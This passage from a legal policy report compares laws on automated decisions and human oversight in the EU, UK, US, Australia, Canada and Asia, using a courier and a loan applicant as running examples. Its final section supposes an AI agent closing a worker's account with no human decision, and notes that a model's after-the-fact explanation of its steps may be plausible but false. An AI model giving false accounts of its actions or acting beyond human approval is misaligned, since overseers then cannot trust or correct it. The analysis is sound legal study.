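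The last row may matter most to job applicants. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model to private employers after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little. A provider that substantially redesigns its product every few months may soon lose the exemption, but a simple scoring tool could keep it for years.

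The amendments did not change the text of Articles 14, 26 and 86, but they softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The amendments kept the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained. Deployers may also reuse parts of their data protection assessments in their fundamental rights assessments, which saves work but may encourage them to overlook harms unrelated to data.

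It is unclear whether the right to an explanation already applies. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also appears broad enough to include this right. An employer that received a request from the designer today would have good arguments for refusing.

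### Standards still to come and a liability law that never came

A provider that follows an official European standard will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Such a standard could give providers a way to test whether oversight is "effective". The law firm COBALT reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the standards and the Commission's guidelines are still in development. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act now also requires guidance on the deployer's duties in Article 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

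Leaving the details to standards is politically problematic because committees of technical experts, many from industry, would make partly moral judgments, such as how many wrongly rejected applicants an overseer may miss. These experts know more than legislators about what is measurable, so they could reasonably set out in the standard how to measure an overseer's performance, leaving a public authority to decide what level is good enough.

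The EU has also dropped a proposed law that would have helped individuals enforce these duties. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, under which courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, a court could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These faults included failing to design the system for effective human oversight, as Article 14 requires. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

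A revised directive on product liability, which covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost chance of a job, so the designer would have to rely on other laws. The GDPR allows claims for damage caused by unlawful data processing, and EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. Poor oversight alone is not enough for compensation under either law, so she could lose even if she proved that nobody competent had supervised the tool.

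## Laws that permit automation and laws that require a human, from 2020

Since 2020, legislators have tried three ways of dividing decisions between people and software. The UK lets software make most significant decisions as long as people can ask for a human review. The EU's law on platform work and a new California law require a person to make certain decisions about workers. Other laws rely mainly on telling people about the software, and sometimes let them opt out or appeal.

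Two cases help to compare these laws. A courier delivers meals through an app until its software flags him for faking deliveries and closes his account. A designer whose income fell during parental leave applies for a loan online, and the lender's software rejects the application.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific law to automate a significant decision. In most cases it needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, which can be its own legitimate interests.

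In return it must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The delivery company can therefore close the courier's account without anyone reviewing his case. He can then demand a human review, but he earns nothing through the app while he waits. The designer is in a similar position, although the wait probably does her less harm.

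The change matters most to people who never complain. Automatic refusals that would be unlawful in the EU because no Article 22 exception applies can all be lawful in the UK if the lender has its safeguards in place.

The Act also puts into law a test that exists in the EU only in guidelines and court rulings. A decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. That should make it harder for a lender to rely on a clerk who always follows the score, but the Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count, and could use them to rule out hurried approvals or to accept them.

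British companies have less reason than European ones to invent a human reviewer, because they can usually automate the decision lawfully. They still have some reason, because the safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Stricter rules remain for sensitive data. An organisation may base a significant automated decision even partly on such data only if the person has given explicit consent or the use of the data serves a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. If the lender's model used a record of the designer's illness, it would probably need her consent.

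This restriction depends on the kind of data used, so it can miss discrimination that occurs through other data. A postcode may correlate closely with ethnic origin without counting as sensitive data. The designer could still complain under equality law, but she would first have to suspect that the model treated her group worse.

Another limit in the Act could help the courier. The Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, which organisations can pursue without weighing them against the individual's interests. They cannot skip this weighing for significant decisions made solely by software, so the delivery company would have to show that its interest in stopping fraud outweighed the harm to couriers it might wrongly suspect.

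### The duty to inquire

When a British official makes a decision after reading an AI system's advice, the new safeguards may not apply, because a person was involved. The official still has an older duty under English public law to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him and held that decision-makers have this duty.

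In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council may base a decision on inputs that it does not fully understand and cannot easily question. If the council cannot explain where an important input came from, or why that input is relevant and reliable, it may struggle to defend the decision.

Suppose a housing officer sees that software has given a tenant a risk score of eight. She cannot tell whether this information will help her answer her question until she knows what the score predicts and how often it is wrong. It might predict missed rent when she has to decide whether the tenant is vulnerable. Reasonable steps could include asking the supplier for error rates and reading the tenant's file.

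A related judgment, *Bridges* (2020), suggests that a supplier's secrecy would be a poor excuse. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though the manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential.

The argument is attractive because the duty falls on the official herself, so it still applies when she takes a real part in the decision. The Dutch officials who received unexplained scores in the childcare scandal would have found that duty hard to meet.

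The duty is not demanding, though. Authorities decide how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries sufficient. The High Court applied this standard in 2014, when it rejected a challenge over where to rebury King Richard III. A successful claimant usually gets a fresh decision, which may be the same as the old one. The duty binds only public bodies, so neither the courier nor the designer could use it against a private company.

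### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the EU closer to the British model. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws, would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR to allow solely automated decisions where a contract, a law or explicit consent supported them. The existing article gives people a right not to face such decisions, then lists exceptions.

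EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The logical difference would be small, since "allowed only if" means the same as "forbidden unless". But courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, so a lender with a doubtful case might do better under a rule that starts by allowing automation.

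The proposal's change to the contract ground would affect more people. At present a lender has trouble showing that automation is "necessary" for a contract, because a clerk could make the decision instead. Under the Commission's text, that possibility would no longer count against the lender. Every loan requires a decision to lend, so this ground might then cover almost any automated credit decision.

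The proposal does include a limit in recital 38 of its preamble, under which an organisation that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. A lender would therefore compare programs with each other, but would not have to consider whether using a person would be less intrusive.

A technocentrist could reasonably welcome this, because the present rule makes a model's legality depend partly on whether people could do the same job, even if less well. The designer would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the refusal, but she would lose the argument that the lender should not have automated the decision. That argument matters more to her while the AI Act's duties for credit tools remain postponed.

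The change's effect on credit bureaus is less clear. SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores when they apply to a bank. However, the existing exception refers to a contract with "a" controller, so a bureau could argue that the bank's contract is enough.

### What the governments agreed

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, soon backed away from part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure.

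Later drafts supported that reading. Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that recital 38 again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. This wording appears in the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and in the June draft of its negotiating position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The statement that automated decisions "are allowed" under certain conditions no longer appears.

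However, both drafts kept the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation could leave a decision to software even if a person could make it. The governments had therefore dropped the change that critics found most alarming in principle but kept the one that would probably matter more to designers. For lenders, the point is weaker because it is in the preamble, and a recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it.

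The Council presidency may have seen this as a clarification of existing law. Its note to governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR changes that would make things simpler for organisations, in areas from research to data breaches, but the list does not include automated decisions. The note also argues that simplification should not substantively change the GDPR's core principles. Even so, the change in recital 38 could be substantive for a bank that now keeps staff to sign refusals.

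On 7 October 2026 the governments' ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they adopted a negotiating mandate. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, writes that the late changes strengthened protection for trade secrets and added a report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The German objections he describes are about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not Article 22.

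None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which it had not done by 25 October. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. The privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, would weaken privacy. Rudl reports that Parliament's position is due in February 2027, so EU leaders will almost certainly miss their target of settling the package by the end of 2026. Until the two sides agree, the present Article 22 applies, along with the judgment on SCHUFA's scores.

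### Platform work in the EU

Separately from the Omnibus, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and it has no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a government misses that deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

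The directive puts a person in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, because the account stays open until somebody acts. It would have ruled out the automatic deactivations for which the Dutch authority fined Uber. It also appears to rule out a short automatic suspension followed by a quick human review, even when the software suspects serious fraud. A platform that wants to protect customers overnight will therefore need a person on duty.

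The requirement would be easy to satisfy with a token signature if it stood alone, since the directive doesn't say how long a manager must spend on a case. Other provisions make that harder:

- The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person with whom he can discuss it.
- If he asks for a review, he must receive a substantiated written answer within two weeks.
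- The people who oversee the system must have the competence, training and authority to override it.
- The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job.
- At least every two years, it must evaluate how the system's decisions affect workers, and involve their representatives.

Overseers under the AI Act lack this protection against retaliation. The protection might also produce better evidence about automation bias, because overseers who are safe from punishment have less reason to follow the software just to protect themselves.

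The directive's main weakness is that it covers only platform work. A warehouse worker whom software rates as too slow must rely instead on the GDPR and national employment law, and the directive offers no guidance to the designer of that software. The only apparent reason to always require a human decision for closing a courier's account, but not for refusing a mortgage, is that platforms had already given legislators many examples of wrongful deactivation.

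### Dismissal in California

California has no general equivalent of Article 22, and American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have restricted automated decisions at work and required employers to notify workers about a wide range of software. He objected that its notice requirements were too broad. SB 947, which he signed into law in September 2026, focuses on discipline and dismissal and requires human involvement in those decisions.

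When software flags an employee for faking deliveries, a person should therefore review the allegation before the employee loses his job. That could catch obvious mistakes, such as a faulty GPS signal that places him miles from the customer. But a manager who reviews the evidence carefully and finds it weak may still be free to dismiss him, because employment in California is normally "at will", meaning either side can end it for any lawful reason.

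A right to a human decision-maker is worth more where the law also requires a good reason for the decision. In many European countries, if the courier were an employee, his manager would have to justify the dismissal to a court, and a score alone would not be enough. In California, the manager may only need to avoid an unlawful reason, such as race or union activity. Huq doubts that humans treat people better than machines do, and this doubt has some force in California, where the law requires a human decision-maker but sets few limits on the decision.

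### Opting out or appealing in California

California's privacy regulator has taken a different approach, with rules that cover a wider range of decisions, those about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must tell people before it uses such a system on them. It must also usually let them opt out, and explain on request how the system reached its result.

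The rules apply if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the European regulators' 2018 guidelines and is more specific than the British Act. A supervisor at the delivery company who can only confirm the software's findings would not meet it.

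A business can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer this, because only people with bad results have a reason to appeal. Separate exceptions cover hiring and allocating work, if the system works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully.

To decide whether to opt out, a person has to predict whether a human or the software will treat her better. LendingClub borrowers who received human review paid higher interest rates on average, so a typical applicant might do better to stay with the software. The designer has a better reason to opt out, because she knows that her income fell for a temporary reason that a model may have missed. The opt-out lets people like her identify themselves as what Meehl called broken-leg cases. An appeal takes less effort, since she needs to mention her parental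 leave only if the model refuses her, but it comes too late to prevent the refusal.

In practice the designer may have neither choice, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Her main protection would be the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program decided. She could learn, for example, that her income was too low, but she could not insist that a person reconsider the refusal.

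### Australia and Canada

Australia's new rule gives individuals the least protection. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use computer programs, and the kinds of personal information involved. The duty covers programs that make a decision and those that do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, so an organisation cannot avoid it simply by having a person make the final decision.

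The designer could read that the lender uses her financial data to assess applications automatically, but she would not learn why it refused her, and the rule gives her no right to a review. Private employers' records about their own staff largely fall outside the Privacy Act, so the courier might benefit only if he were a contractor. These disclosures will probably be most useful to journalists, researchers and regulators, who could use them to find systems worth investigating. Robodebt's critics had to piece together how averaging worked from individual debt letters and cases. They would have learned from a sentence in a privacy policy that the program existed, but not that its arithmetic was unlawful.

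Canada sets stricter rules for its own federal agencies. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required an agency to complete a questionnaire about each new system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The answers place the system at one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Agencies must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

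This arrangement directs human attention to the decisions that can do the most damage, which makes more sense than requiring it everywhere or nowhere. It is weakened by the fact that the agency answers the questionnaire itself and has an interest in a low score. The directive could benefit a federal employee dismissed with the help of software, but it does not apply to the courier's app or the designer's bank. A Quebec law does cover private companies, and requires them to tell people about decisions made exclusively by software, give reasons on request and let people put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

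### Brazil, China and South Korea

| Country and law | What the courier and the designer could ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, in force since 2020 | A review of a decision made solely by software, and information about its criteria | The reviewer need not be human, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019 |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021 | An explanation of a decision with a major effect on them, and the right to refuse one made solely by software | The law does not describe how a person should reach the new decision |
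| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, with rules on automated decisions since 2024 | An explanation of a fully automated decision, and in some cases the right to refuse it | They cannot refuse a decision that rests on consent, a law or a contract |

The exception for contracts removes much of the Korean right to refuse, because both the courier and the designer are dealing with a company over a contract. South Korea's separate AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires human supervision of high-impact systems, including those used to assess loans.

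### Whether these laws cover AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal in steps, such as searching records, writing messages and changing accounts. During 2026 a case emerged for applying the existing laws on automated decisions to agents. It rests on the laws' wording, which generally concerns a decision's effect and the part a person played in it, whatever kind of software was involved. The UK's data protection regulator argued in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data.

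Suppose the delivery company tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of fraud alerts. The agent reads the courier's trip records, asks him for an explanation, rejects it and closes his account. This would be unlawful under the Platform Work Directive because no human made the decision. In the UK it could be lawful if the courier could obtain a human review. Both results would be the same if the software followed a list of fixed rules instead.

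The argument is persuasive for a case this simple, but agents make some of the legal tests harder to apply, partly because it is harder to identify the decision. The agent may have settled the matter earlier, when it chose not to check whether the courier's phone had lost its signal. The SCHUFA judgment offers a way to handle this. It treated an earlier step as a decision because that step largely determined the outcome.

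Human involvement is also harder to judge. A manager might approve the agent's general plan but never see the courier's case, so she would have a role in the policy but not in the decision about him. Or she might approve each closure after reading the agent's summary. An accurate summary could still leave out a fact that would have changed her mind, so she would need access to the original records and enough time to use them.

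An agent may also handle two similar cases through different steps, which makes its decisions harder to explain. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to describe the procedure it actually applied. To do so, the company will need a log of what the agent did, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may be plausible but false.

People affected by decisions can use agents as well. The designer could have an agent apply to 20 lenders and request a human review of every refusal. If many applicants did the same, reviews would become far more expensive, and lenders would be tempted to have their own agents do them. In the EU and the UK, a review by an agent would not count as human intervention. Brazilian law no longer requires a human reviewer, so an agent's review could be enough there.
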